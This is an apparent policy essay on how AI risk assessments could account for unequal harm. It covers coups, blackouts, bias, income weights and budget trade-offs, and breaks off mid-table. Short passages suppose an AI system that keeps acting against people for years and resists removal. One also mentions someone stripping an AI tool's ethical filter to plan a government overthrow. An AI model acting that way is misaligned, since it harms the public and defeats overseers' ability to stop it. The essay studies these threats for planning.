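Nobody has yet used AI to take over a country, so this case relies on history and reasoning. *Comments on NIST AI Risk Management Framework Initial Draft Paper* (2022) includes the example of an AI tool that advises businesses on how to defeat their competitors. The commenter suggested that enemies of the state could remove the tool's ethical filter and use it to plan the overthrow of a government, but did not discuss who would suffer afterwards.

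Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers, any of whom might refuse to cooperate. If AI systems could do enough of the policing, administration and fighting, a small group could govern without most of these people. Almost everyone outside that group would lose some protection, including wealthy people whose property the new rulers wanted.

Minorities and political opponents would probably be in the most danger. Mass surveillance in Xinjiang already provides some evidence of this. In 2019 Human Rights Watch described how police there used a data system to flag people for investigation. The authorities had detained large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims in the region. This example shows how automated systems can make persecution easier, although it involved a state tightening existing control rather than a sudden seizure of power.

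The poorest people are not always the main targets. The Khmer Rouge persecuted educated city-dwellers as well as ethnic minorities, and Stalin's government deported better-off peasants. Wealth can help people escape if they leave early enough, but it can also make them targets.

The commenter's claim depends partly on how "disadvantaged" is defined. If it can mean having less legal protection than average, a dictator can make any group disadvantaged by removing its protection. Almost any persecution would then count as harming the disadvantaged, and the claim would be true by definition. To test it fairly, planners have to identify disadvantaged groups by their status before the event.

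It is unclear which countries would be most exposed. Weak courts and legislatures make a takeover easier, but people inside the leading AI companies and their governments would have the most capable systems first. Recovery could be very slow in any country, because past dictatorships often fell when soldiers or officials changed sides, and AI systems doing those jobs might not.

### Loss of control short of extinction

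Bengio and colleagues identify three features of an AI system's surroundings that affect how much harm a loss of control could do: the importance of the services it works with, what it can reach, and what it has permission to do. A system that manages a power grid and can issue its own commands is more dangerous on all three counts than a chatbot that answers questions about train times.

Rich countries would likely be hit first, since they have automated more. More than half of working-age people use AI in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, compared with under a tenth in many lower-income countries. Personal use is only a rough guide to how many power stations and hospitals depend on AI, but the two probably rise together.

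The global IT outage of July 2024 is a useful analogy. A faulty update to security software grounded flights and disrupted hospitals in many countries but had little effect in China, where few organisations used the product. Exposure depended on who had bought the software rather than on poverty. Unlike an AI agent, the faulty update did not keep acting while engineers tried to remove it.

Poor countries could still suffer badly from a failure that began elsewhere. If ports and payment systems in rich countries stopped working for a month, countries that import their grain, fuel and medicines would run short. A farmer who grows most of the family's food might manage, but a poor family in a city would face higher prices within weeks. Modelling of how the war in Ukraine affected hunger in poor countries gives this some support.

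Recovery would depend on scarce engineers. An AI company dealing with thousands of broken systems at once would probably help its largest customers and the government that regulates it first. A clinic in a small country might wait a long time, even if its patients were in more danger.

It is much harder to say who would suffer if an AI system kept acting against people for years. The system might not distinguish between rich and poor. People could be in danger because they lived near resources it was using, or because they could stop it. Existing inequality would still affect who could move away or store food, but there is no past event from which to estimate how much.

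### If everyone dies

In the most extreme case, loss of control over AI leads to human extinction. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) describes possible consequences that humanity might be unable to withstand or reverse. Extinction would kill rich and poor alike, so the argument from disadvantage gives no extra reason to prioritize it.

Counting years of life lost does make the harm unequal between countries, because poor countries have younger populations and would lose more years per person. Within a country, poorer people often have fewer years to lose. Men in the most deprived tenth of areas in England live nearly ten years less than men in the least deprived tenth, so a 40-year-old man in a deprived area has fewer expected years left. It would be absurd to conclude that his death matters less, so years of life lost are a poor basis for arguing that the harm is unequal.

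Severe AI risks can still be unfair because some people impose them and gain from them, while others only bear them. Suppose that a new AI system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone and will make its developer's shareholders rich. A shareholder in California and a farmer in Malawi face the same risk of death, but only the shareholder stands to gain. The farmer also cannot vote for the politicians who regulate the developer. This is a strong reason to give people in other countries a say, and perhaps to make developers pay for more safeguards. It would apply even if everyone in the world had the same income.

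The number of people who would die and the loss of all future generations may be reason enough to prevent extinction, whether or not the disadvantaged would suffer most.

Unequal harm matters much more in a disaster that most people survive than in an extinction. Suppose a disaster kills 600,000 people in a country of 60 million, 400,000 from the poorer half and 200,000 from the richer half. If better planning could lower the poorer half's death rate to that of the richer half, it would save 200,000 lives. In an extinction everyone dies, so there is no safer group whose protection planners could extend to others.

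A risk register might cover both partial and total disasters under a single "loss of control" entry. Planners would do better to list them separately, because evidence about unequal harm could change how they prepare for a partial disaster but not for a total one.

### Countries that build AI and countries that do not

The United States produced 64.5 per cent of notable AI models in 2024 and China 24.2 per cent, according to figures that Bengio and colleagues cite. Most governments therefore have to deal with systems that companies design and update in other countries.

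People in countries that build AI models are not necessarily safer than people elsewhere. They live near the companies, use the products heavily and could be the first victims if an insider misused a powerful model. But their governments can demand tests or order a company to switch a model off. Other governments may learn about a fault only after it has reached their countries, and may have no legal power over the company responsible. Britain is in between, because it relies heavily on foreign models but has a public institute that can test some of them.

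Dependence on a few AI providers is itself a risk. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* warns that a few companies in a few economies control the most advanced models, the chips and the data centres. It advises developing countries to make sure their national systems can work with several providers. This could limit the damage if one model failed or its owner withdrew it, although different models may share the same weaknesses. Backup systems also cost money, and the Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* points out that many of these governments already have high public debt.

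However, safety rules that delayed useful AI systems by several years might harm poor countries more than rich ones. The World Bank thinks AI could help developing countries achieve in a decade what might otherwise take a century, for example by bringing medical screening to places with few doctors. The head of the International Monetary Fund, Kristalina Georgieva, has called the risk of falling behind on AI "most profound" in developing economies (Xinhua, *Risk of falling behind on AI most profound in developing economies*, 2026). Rules that applied only to the most dangerous uses would harm poor countries much less.

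### Who suffers from frequent AI harms

Everyday AI harms have actual victims, whom researchers can study. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted each patient's medical costs, which its designers treated as a measure of how sick the patient was. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, the algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs. Correcting this would have raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

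Other cases show a similar pattern. NIST tested facial recognition software in 2019 and found that many algorithms wrongly matched two different people 10 to 100 times as often when the faces were Asian or African American as when they were white. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. It used a risk model that treated foreign nationality as a warning sign, and many of the victims were poor or from immigrant families.

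The UK government warns in its analysis that biased data could make AI "particularly harmful for vulnerable groups". The American Civil Liberties Union told NIST in its *Call for Comments AI Risk Management Framework* (2022) that the criminal justice and child welfare systems disproportionately target Black and Indigenous communities, and that both increasingly use discriminatory AI. The submission mostly cites other people's research and does not estimate how many people AI has harmed.

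It is less clear who is harmed most by fraud. In US consumer reports, people in their twenties say they lost money to fraud more often than people in their seventies do, but the typical loss is much larger among people over 80. These figures cover all fraud, not only fraud that uses AI. Bengio and colleagues find that individual AI scams are well documented, but that there is little systematic data on how common or severe they are. They left bias out of their 2026 report to concentrate on newer risks, so its absence is not evidence that the problem has gone away.

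Frequent harms can be extremely unequal because the systems that cause them often deal only with disadvantaged people. A faulty benefits algorithm can take money only from people who claim benefits, while a blackout affects everyone on the grid. If a government ranked harms only by how unequally they were shared, it would probably put biased benefit decisions above most severe AI events.

But harm to disadvantaged people also depends on how many people are harmed, not only on the share who are disadvantaged. Suppose that biased systems seriously harm 10,000 people a year, 90 per cent of them (9,000) from the poorest fifth of the population, and that a severe event would harm a million people at once, 25 per cent of them (250,000) from the same group. If every victim suffers equally, the event causes more expected harm to the poorest fifth when its annual probability is above 3.6 per cent.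 If each of the event's victims suffers ten times as much, the threshold falls to 0.36 per cent. Even a government that counted only harm to the poor could therefore reasonably put the severe event first, but it would need an estimate of the event's likelihood to justify doing so.

Better-documented harms are also not necessarily larger. Even frequent harms often go unrecorded, since a person may never learn that an algorithm rejected their application. The UK government acknowledges "critical data gaps", particularly about the most vulnerable people.

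The two kinds of harm can also occur together. The ACLU pointed out that COVID-19 suddenly changed how people worked, travelled and shopped, which made many predictive models unreliable. If a disaster changes some groups' lives more than others', models may make more mistakes about those groups. After a severe AI event, a benefits office might use an algorithm to decide who receives emergency payments. People who had lost their homes or jobs would be least like the people in the algorithm's training data, so it could wrongly reject them when they most needed the money.

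## Counting unequal harm in the assessment

Evidence about who would suffer in a severe AI event affects a national risk ranking only if officials include it in the assessment. The simplest way is to report the harm to each group alongside the total. Officials can also multiply the loss by a vulnerability score, give extra weight to poor people's financial losses, or replace the monetary total with a measure of everyone's well-being. Each successive method is more ambitious and leaves more of the decision to a formula.

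### Reporting harm by group

Suppose a long power cut would kill 6,000 people in a country of 60 million.

| Group | People | Deaths | Deaths per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest fifth | 12 million | 2,400 | 20 |
| Everyone else | 48 million | 3,600 | 7.5 |
| Whole country | 60 million | 6,000 | 10 |

The full table doesn't change the power cut's place in the ranking, but it gives planners a reason to treat the groups differently, which the bottom row alone does not. They can see that the poorest fifth die at 2.7 times the rate of everyone else, and ask why. Perhaps many of the poorest fifth depend on electrical medical equipment and cannot afford a backup battery. If so, handing out batteries might save more lives per pound than strengthening the grid.

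For each scenario, the UK Cabinet Office already collects qualitative data on disproportionate effects on vulnerable people, and a separate group of experts reviews it. But officials do not include these effects in the seven kinds of impact they score. Two emergencies with the same deaths and costs can therefore share a square on the risk matrix even if one mainly kills disabled people. The COVID-19 inquiry called for officials to assess effects on vulnerable people, but this would change the ranking only if they also scored those effects.

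The Public Sector Equality Duty legally requires departments to consider how their decisions affect people with protected characteristics, which include age, disability, race and sex. Poverty is not a protected characteristic, but the Cabinet Office encourages risk owners to look beyond the legal list. The law requires only "due regard", so a department that finds an unequal effect and considers it properly can leave its plan unchanged and still comply.

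Officials also mainly score harm inside Britain. If an AI failure stopped shipping and caused hunger in poor countries, most of that suffering would add little to the risk's score.

The UK government also lists "disproportionate impact on vulnerable persons" as one of its 26 chronic risks. Its 2025 analysis includes one definition of a vulnerable person: someone who needs special care, support or protection because of age, disability, or risk of abuse or neglect. The government adds that the groups vary with the context and often overlap. It says AI could bring benefits through personal tutoring and health advice, but warns that it may take work away from lower-income families.

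A separate entry draws attention to unequal harm, but it is strange to list unequal harm as a risk in itself because it happens during other emergencies, such as floods, blackouts and pandemics. The official who plans for blackouts may never open the chapter on vulnerable people. The analysis partly deals with this by mapping links between the entry and other risks. But the entry, like the other chronic risks, has no probability, so nobody can use it to adjust a score.

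Most scenarios are also too imprecise to divide harm among many groups. If officials divided the 6,000 deaths by five age bands, two sexes, five ethnic groups, disability status and five income bands, they would have 500 groups with an average of 12 deaths each. Officials would do better to choose a few groups for whom the hazard is likely to differ, and to say why.

### Multiplying by a vulnerability index

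The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) goes a step further with its National Risk Index, which compares the danger from 18 natural hazards across American counties and neighbourhoods. AI is not one of the hazards, but the method could apply to any risk with an estimated loss. FEMA's *Determining Risk* gives the formula:

Risk = expected annual loss × community risk factor

The expected annual loss is in dollars and covers buildings, agriculture and people. To get the community risk factor, FEMA divides a community's social vulnerability by its resilience, then converts the result to a multiplier between 0.5 and 2. A county with expected losses of $10 million a year could therefore score anywhere from $5 million to $20 million, depending on its vulnerability and resilience.

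FEMA's *National Risk Index Technical Documentation* (2023) explains where these numbers came from. The vulnerability score combined 16 characteristics, such as poverty, disability, crowded housing and not having a car, and the resilience score combined 49 others. FEMA considered several ranges for the multiplier, including 0.2 to 5, and acknowledged that researchers know little about how such scores relate to the harm people experience. It chose 0.5 to 2 partly because this resembled earlier versions of the index and did not give a few places extreme values. With a range of 0.2 to 5, the two counties would have scored $50 million and $2 million, a 25-fold difference instead of a fourfold one.

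A more basic limitation of the index for national ranking is that FEMA applies the same community risk factor to every hazard in a county. If a county's expected losses are higher from hurricanes than from tornadoes, hurricanes still rank higher after both are multiplied by that factor. The national order can change only when hazards strike different places, and many severe AI events would strike everywhere at once. The method is much better suited to deciding which county needs help first.

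Vulnerability also depends on the hazard. Living in a mobile home is a serious danger in a tornado but makes little difference in a payment system failure, when savings and a supply of cash would matter more. An index for AI risks would need to measure different characteristics for each scenario.

A multiplier also can't correct a bad estimate of the loss. FEMA conceded that its usual method, which relies on past frequency, makes it difficult to estimate losses from rare, high-consequence events. Among the rare hazards it considered, only earthquakes had good enough data for a better method. Multiplying by at most 2 makes little difference when estimates are as uncertain as those in the event tree for loss of control.

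The index has changed since 2023. GAO's *Disaster Risk* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, says that FEMA folded it into another planning tool in December 2025 and replaced the source of its vulnerability data. Officials said they did this "to better align with administration priorities" while still complying with the law. The old data included racial and ethnic minority status among the 16 characteristics, but the new Census Bureau data do not. This is a substantial omission if the index is to reflect disasters like COVID-19, in which ethnic gaps often departed further from their usual size than income gaps did.

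A FEMA working group had rejected the Census data in 2022 because it worried that errors could make vulnerable communities look less vulnerable, and the reverse. After the switch, more than half of counties had different vulnerability values, but GAO found that FEMA had not tested how this affected their overall risk scores. The Department of Homeland Security replied that it had done a sensitivity analysis and didn't need to do more because it planned no further regular updates to the index. GAO disagreed on both points. A county's position may therefore have moved because of the new data alone, without any change in its hazards or people, and users have no easy way to tell.

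### Weighting money by income

Distributional weights rest on a simple idea, which is that losing £1,000 hurts a poor family more than a rich one. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's guide to appraising spending proposals, gives this formula:

Weight = (national median income ÷ group's median income)^1.3

The median is the income of the household in the middle. Officials first adjust incomes for the size and make-up of each household, since a single person can live better on £30,000 than a family of four. They then multiply the group's gain or loss by its weight.

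| Group's income compared with the national median | Weight |
|---|---|
| A quarter | 6.06 |
| Half | 2.46 |
| The same | 1 |
| Double | 0.41 |

Suppose that automated decisions wrongly cost people on half the median income £500 million a year, and that a rare AI event has an expected cost of £1 billion a year, all of it falling on people with the median income. The rare event is twice as large before weighting by income, but weighting raises the frequent harm to £1.23 billion and leaves the rare event at £1 billion. The person who wrote to NIST in 2022 expected that considering fairness would move rare disasters up the list, but in this example it moves the rare event below the frequent harm.

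The result depends on who would bear the rare loss. Divide the population into fifths with incomes of 50, 75, 100, 135 and 220 per cent of the median (invented, but not far-fetched figures). The same £1 billion then has very different weighted values:

| How the £1 billion falls | Weighted loss |
|---|---|
| In proportion to income | £0.87 billion |
| All on people with the median income | £1.00 billion |
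| Equally on everyone | £1.19 billion |
| 30% on the poorest fifth, the rest equally on the others | £1.35 billion |

The rare event ranks above the frequent harm only in the last case. Officials can apply this test without knowing the exact share of the loss that the poorest fifth would bear. The rare event ranks first if that share is more than about 23 per cent, assuming the rest falls equally on the other four groups. HM Treasury calls such a threshold a "switching value" and requires officials to calculate switching values for their preferred option.

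How much each victim loses matters too. The Green Book formula uses people's income before the loss, which works well for small losses but understates ruinous ones, because each further pound lost does more harm. If the rare event took half the income of every median earner it hit, a full calculation with the same power of 1.3 would value the £1 billion loss at £1.54 billion, and the event would return to first place. The size of each victim's loss is a better argument for giving priority to some rare disasters than the inequality of their effects. The argument applies only when people are ruined, and it applies equally when a frequent harm ruins them one at a time.

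**Analysts have to choose the power, and researchers disagree about it.** It measures how quickly an extra pound loses its value as people get richer. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance: discounting*, which covers how to compare costs in different years, assumes 1.0 for what is essentially the same quantity and lists other estimates of 1.3 and 1.5.

| Power | Weighted frequent harm | Rare event on median earners |
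|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | £1.00 billion | £1 billion |
| 1.3 | £1.23 billion | £1 billion |
| 1.4 | £1.32 billion | £1 billion |
| 1.5 | £1.41 billion | £1 billion |

The two risks rank equally with one of the Treasury's numbers, but the frequent harm ranks clearly higher with the other. So it is sensible that the Green Book requires officials to present weighted figures beside unweighted ones.

The Green Book also tells officials to use summary measures of value only to compare options with the same objective, so it is not a manual for ranking national risks. Officials can use these measures to choose between two ways to protect hospitals from a power cut, but not to rank power cuts against mistaken benefit decisions. Anyone who uses the weights in a risk register should say that this goes beyond their official purpose.

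The United States briefly had a similar policy. Circular A-4 is the White House budget office's guidance on analysing the costs and benefits of regulations. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (Febrizio, Hay and Xie, 2025) reports that the November 2023 version recommended weights with a power of 1.4. Agencies could decide when to analyse effects on different groups, but always had to publish the traditional, unweighted figures. The guidance also dropped the default assumption that people are neutral about risk. This change would have let agencies count a small chance of ruin as worse than a certain small loss of the same expected size.

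The guidance applied to newly proposed rules from March 2024. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the budget office to revoke the 2023 version and bring back the one from 2003, in an executive order titled *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*. The office did so in February, so federal agencies had less than a year to use the weights, too little time to learn much about how they work in practice. Susan Dudley, a former head of the White House office that reviews regulations, told E&E News that revoking the 2023 version "was the right thing to do".

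### Giving priority to the worse off

A social welfare function is a formula that turns a description of how well everyone's life goes into a single score. The legal scholar Matthew Adler has developed a version for public policy that gives priority to the worse off, which philosophers call prioritarianism. In its simplest form:

Score = sum of *g*(each person's lifetime well-being)

The function *g* rises more slowly as well-being increases. If *g* is the square root and well-being runs from 0 to 100, a 9-point gain adds 1 to the score for someone who starts at 16, but only about 0.5 for someone who starts at 81.

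Adler's approach goes further than the Treasury's distributional weights, which reflect the fact that a pound usually does more good for a poor person. It also counts the same improvement in *well-being* for more when it goes to someone who is worse off. That person need not be poor, because well-being can include health and length of life as well as income.

When outcomes are uncertain, planners must choose between fair chances and fair outcomes. Suppose two people need a vaccine but there is only one dose. If one person gets the whole dose, that person will have a well-being of 100 and the other will die, with a well-being of 0. If a doctor splits the dose, both will live but be badly ill, with a well-being of 36 each. A planner who wants fair chances works out each person's expected well-being and then takes its square root. A planner who wants fair outcomes takes the square root of each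 person's well-being in each possible outcome and then averages over the possibilities.

| Plan | Score for fair chances | Score for fair outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Give the dose to a named person | 10 | 10 |
| Toss a coin | 14.1 | 10 |
| Split the dose | 12 | 12 |

Someone who cares about fair chances prefers the coin toss, since each person can expect 50. Someone who cares about fair outcomes prefers to split the dose, and sees no difference between tossing a coin and choosing a person, because one of them dies either way. Both positions are reasonable. The coin toss seems fairer than choosing a person, but that does little for the person who loses.

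The choice between fair chances and fair outcomes affects how much a rare disaster counts. Suppose everyone has a well-being of 50 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying, which would reduce it to 0. Each person's expected loss is 0.05. Under fair chances, this risk is as bad as a certain loss of 0.05 for everyone, but under fair outcomes it is twice as bad, because a few people lose everything.

That is a reason to rank deadly harms higher, whether or not they come from rare disasters. A software error that kills patients one by one gets the same extra weight as a disaster that kills the same number at once, provided the victims are equally well off. Catastrophe aversion would give the disaster more weight.

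A method that gives priority to the worse off can still count a rich person's early death as a greater harm than a poor person's if officials choose the function *g* carelessly. Suppose a poor man would have a lifetime well-being of 50 and a rich man 100, and an early death would halve each. With the square root, the rich man's death lowers the score by 2.9 and the poor man's by 2.1, because the rich man loses more well-being and the priority for the poor man is too weak to make up for it. If *g* is a logarithm, the two deaths count equally, and with an even stronger priority the poor man's death counts for more.

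Officials using this method would also need to know each group's income, health and lifespan under every possible outcome of every scenario, and have a way to combine them on one scale. Britain's risk register does not attempt this, and for severe AI events most of the inputs would be guesses. For now, the method is more useful as a check on simpler ones, because planners have to state what they mean by fairness to use it.

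### Objections to the numbers

Income weights can make a poor person's death count for more than a rich person's, though most people would say it should not. Without weights, poor people's lives count for less if officials value safety by what each group will pay for it. Weights could exactly offset this, so that every death counted the same. But the economist Kip Viscusi argues in *Why Office of Management and Budget's OMB Social Welfare Function Is Not Society's Social Welfare Function* that the evidence does not support an exact offset, and that weighting would therefore protect people unequally.

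HM Treasury avoids the problem by valuing deaths at an average for the whole population and applying its weights to changes in income. This is fair to individuals, but it can change how risks rank. Suppose a frequent harm causes £600 million a year in purely financial losses to people on half the median income. A rare event has an expected loss of £1 billion a year to the same people, of which £800 million represents deaths. The weights raise the frequent harm to £1.48 billion but the rare event to only £1.29 billion. The frequent harm now ranks higher, even though the same people suffer both, because most of the rare event's loss is deaths, which are not weighted. Officials can avoid this by listing deaths and money separately for each group.

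Weighting benefits to poor people more heavily can justify a project that helps them less than cash would. In Viscusi's example, summarised by Healthcare Economist (2024), a sea wall costs $1,000 per house and protects homes worth $25,000 from a 1 per cent risk. It prevents an expected loss of $250 per house, so it fails an ordinary cost-benefit test. Under the US weights, each poor owner's house would count as $116,000, which would raise the benefit to $1,160, and the wall would pass. But the owners would be better off with $1,000 in cash, because the wall would still save each of them only $250 on average.

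This objection is strong when the government would actually pay the money. Often it would not, and then poor owners get neither the wall nor the cash. Cash is also no substitute for protection against an event that kills people or stops the government from making payments. The objection is therefore stronger for frequent financial losses, which governments can repay, than for severe disasters.

**Combining a vulnerability index with distributional weights can count the same disadvantage twice.** A poor family may lose more in a flood because its home is flimsy, and losing the same amount of money may also harm it more. It is right to count both effects, but a vulnerability index mixes them because it includes poverty as well as housing. Multiplying FEMA's highest factor of 2 by a distributional weight of 2.46 would make a dollar of loss count almost five times, and part of that increase would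 be double counting. FEMA's expected losses also draw on past losses, which may already be higher in vulnerable places.

Enterprise Community Partners (2022), an American housing nonprofit, had to avoid counting vulnerability twice when it built a risk tool for its properties. It did not multiply the five hazard scores it took from FEMA by vulnerability, because FEMA had already done so. It multiplied scores from other sources, such as the fire score, by a vulnerability factor of 0.75 to 1.25. British officials could avoid the same double counting by recording, next to each figure, which adjustments it already contains.

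FEMA had no vulnerability score for 791 neighbourhoods, so it filled most of the gaps with values from nearby ones. That is reasonable, but it could make a poor estate surrounded by rich suburbs look safer than it is. Very low reported incomes can also distort the weights. With a power of 1.3, somebody who reports an income of 1 per cent of the median gets a weight of about 400, although they might be a student with wealthy parents or a business owner who had a bad year. Analysts therefore set a minimum income for the calculation. Equitable Growth (2025), a US think tank, calls these thresholds "an arbitrary choice" that sometimes makes a noticeable difference to the result, and recommends that analysts agree on a common set.

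For severe AI events, officials would have to guess most of the distribution. They can still test whether the ranking changes across a plausible range of distributions, as with the 23 per cent tipping point. If it does not, the missing data matter less.

Distributional weights hide a political choice, and so does leaving them out. An unweighted total gives every pound a weight of 1, whoever loses it. In *Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025), Equitable Growth argues that this biases analysis against people on low incomes. An opponent can reply that a weight of 1 is simple and hard to manipulate, whereas officials could try different powers, income groups and thresholds until they got the answer they wanted. FEMA's change of data in 2025 suggests that this worry is realistic, whichever party governs.

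The best protection is to set the method before anyone sees the ranking, publish the unweighted figures alongside the weighted ones, and report the weighting exponent at which the order changes. Ministers would then have to defend their choice openly. A register that published only weighted scores would be worse than one that used no weights.

### Revising NIST's framework

People in the United States also disagree about whether official AI guidance should mention some kinds of unequal harm at all. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI Risk Management Framework. The administration presented this as a matter of free speech and said the AI systems the government buys should reflect "truth rather than social engineering agendas". On this view, a technical standards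 body should help companies build reliable products and stay out of contested social questions.

Critics answer that unequal errors are a technical matter too. The American health algorithm that underestimated Black patients' needs was wrong about how sick they were, and its developers could find the mistake only by comparing groups. If the guidance drops such comparisons, companies may stop making them. The research institute Data & Society made a related case more than a year before the plan, in its *Response to Request for Information (RFI) Related to NIST's Assignments* (2024). It asked NIST to preserve and expand the framework's coverage of social effects, and to involve historically marginalised communities before companies deploy their systems. It also pointed out that generative AI performs worse in languages with little training data, which a company could easily miss if it tested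 only in English.

The effect depends largely on how NIST interprets the instruction. Version 1.0 mentions diversity, equity and inclusion most directly where it recommends that a diverse team carry out the work. It covers harmful bias and harm to particular groups elsewhere. If NIST deleted the recommendation and left the other passages largely alone, a company following the new version would still check whether its system fails for some people more than others. A broader revision could also remove the guidance that prompts this check.

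NIST is still revising the framework, so organisations still use version 1.0. The Action Plan does not direct NIST to remove catastrophic risks from the framework, and it calls for the government to evaluate the national security dangers of the most advanced models. The next version could therefore cover rare, severe events more fully but who suffers in them less, even though the 2022 commenter had given unequal suffering as a reason to pay attention to such events.

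## Turning the ranking into spending, duties and reviews

COVID-19 showed Britain that ranking a risk highly does not by itself prepare a country for it. The government also has to turn the ranking into budgets, legal duties and dates. Some critics object to devoting limited money and official attention to disasters that may never happen when AI is already harming people.

### The charge of distraction

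In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models. The four researchers listed on that paper, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, publicly criticised the letter. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* reports that they supported some of its proposals, such as watermarks to distinguish real from synthetic media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. According to the DAIR Institute's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. In Reuters'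 *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell calls ignoring active harms "a privilege that some of us don't have".

By contrast, the anonymous commenter who wrote to NIST appealed to the interests of disadvantaged people to argue for more attention to rare disasters.

Others soon made complaints like those of Gebru and colleagues. *Nature*'s editors urged people to stop talking about AI doomsday "when AI poses risks today". The House of Lords thought fears of extinction were exaggerated and should not distract policymakers, although it did not rule out a catastrophe. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* adds an objection from poorer countries, warning that rich countries may try to reduce future suffering while ignoring present suffering. It gives misinformation in Kenya as an example of a present danger.

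*Big bang, low bar* answers the *Nature* editorial with the risk-management principle that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. This is a good reason to assess severe AI events, but it does not determine how much a government should spend on them.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks down the argument that talk of extinction distracts from AI's present harms. One version says that such talk creates hype and investment. For this to be a distraction, the hype must have grown, the talk must have caused the growth, and the hype must have drawn effort away from people whom AI is harming now. A simpler explanation, according to the paper, is that ChatGPT increased both investment and worry. The paper also notes that AI companies show strong concern about immediate harms that could damage their brands.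 This is only limited reassurance, because a family whose benefit claim a model wrongly rejects may never learn which company supplied the model.

Two forum posts, *Attention on existential risk from AI* and *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, argue that concern about future AI dangers does not generally take away from concern about present ones. This may be true of people's worries, but it is harder to believe of spending from a fixed budget, because a pound spent on one danger is not available for another.

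### What the experiments measured

The best evidence on people's worries about AI comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in 2024: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines, with short introductory texts, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the results.

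Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how big their impact would be. The table shows the effect of reading the existential headlines compared with reading nothing.

| What people rated | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12* |
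| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42* | +0.11* |

The asterisks mark results that were not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual 5 per cent level three or four would look significant even if the headlines had no effect.

The headlines made people more worried about existential harm, as expected, and mostly did not make them less worried about immediate harm. The exception was in May, when worry about immediate harm fell by 0.42 points, but this only just missed significance after the correction and did not recur in the larger June experiment. The June figures imply a 95 per cent range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a drop as large as May's is unlikely among Americans, though that experiment included no Britons.

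People in the June experiment thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. But they rated the impact of the two about equally. They probably thought extinction would be worse than biased hiring, but a ten-point scale may have too few points to show how much worse. Britain's five-point impact scale has the same problem.

Hoes and Gilardi measured opinions shortly after people had read a few headlines. Ministers and civil servants hear about a subject for years and, unlike survey participants, have to choose between programmes. A person can worry more about extinction without worrying less about bias, but a committee with ten days of hearings has to leave something out. In a University of Zurich announcement, Hoes concluded only that talk of distant dangers does not "automatically" make people less alert to present ones. *Anthropomorphism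 in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise finds that the experiments are evidence against distraction among individuals but do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It contrasts the experiments with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

Institutions do show some signs of narrowing their attention. When the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it announced that the institute would not focus on bias. Bengio and colleagues also left bias out of their 2026 report. Neither case shows that money moved from bias to severe risks, and in Britain politics may explain the change better than fear of catastrophe does. Researchers could test the claim about budgets by comparing spending on discrimination cases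 before and after governments set up institutes for severe AI risks, then comparing the change with that in similar countries that set up none.

### Measures that serve both aims

Some spending helps with both kinds of harm. An office that collects reports of AI incidents can log a model that wrongly stops welfare payments as well as an agent that breaks into a hospital's records. Outside testers with access to a model can look for both biased decisions and dangerous abilities. A benefits office with enough trained staff to process claims by hand can correct mistakes in normal times and keep paying people when the model fails. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political harms of existing AI can make other threats to humanity worse, so reducing those harms can also lower the risk of catastrophe.

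Separate budgets can lead officials to reject such measures. In the invented case from the start, wrongly stopped payments cost £40 million a year and a severe AI event had an expected loss of £50 million. Suppose trained staff would cost £10 million a year and prevent 15 per cent of the first loss and 10 per cent of the second. That is worth £6 million to the officials responsible for welfare payments and £5 million to those responsible for emergencies. Neither group would pay the £10 million from its own budget, although the total benefit is £11 million.

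The two aims also compete. A regulator with one vacancy may have to choose between a virologist who can judge whether a model helps to design a pathogen and someone who can check a benefits algorithm for bias. A company that publishes how its safeguards failed may help attackers, but if it keeps the failure confidential, people harmed by the system may never find out. Restricting access to a powerful model could hinder criminals, but also the outside researchers who look for discrimination.

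### Three ways to divide a budget

Suppose a government has £100 million a year to spend on AI risks and allocates it in blocks of £20 million. Each extra block spent on a problem saves fewer lives than the one before.

| Block | Lives saved from frequent harms | Expected lives saved from rare, severe events |
|---|---|---|
| First | 30 | 40 |
| Second | 24 | 16 |
| Third | 18 | 8 |
| Fourth | 12 | 4 |
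| Fifth | 6 | 2 |

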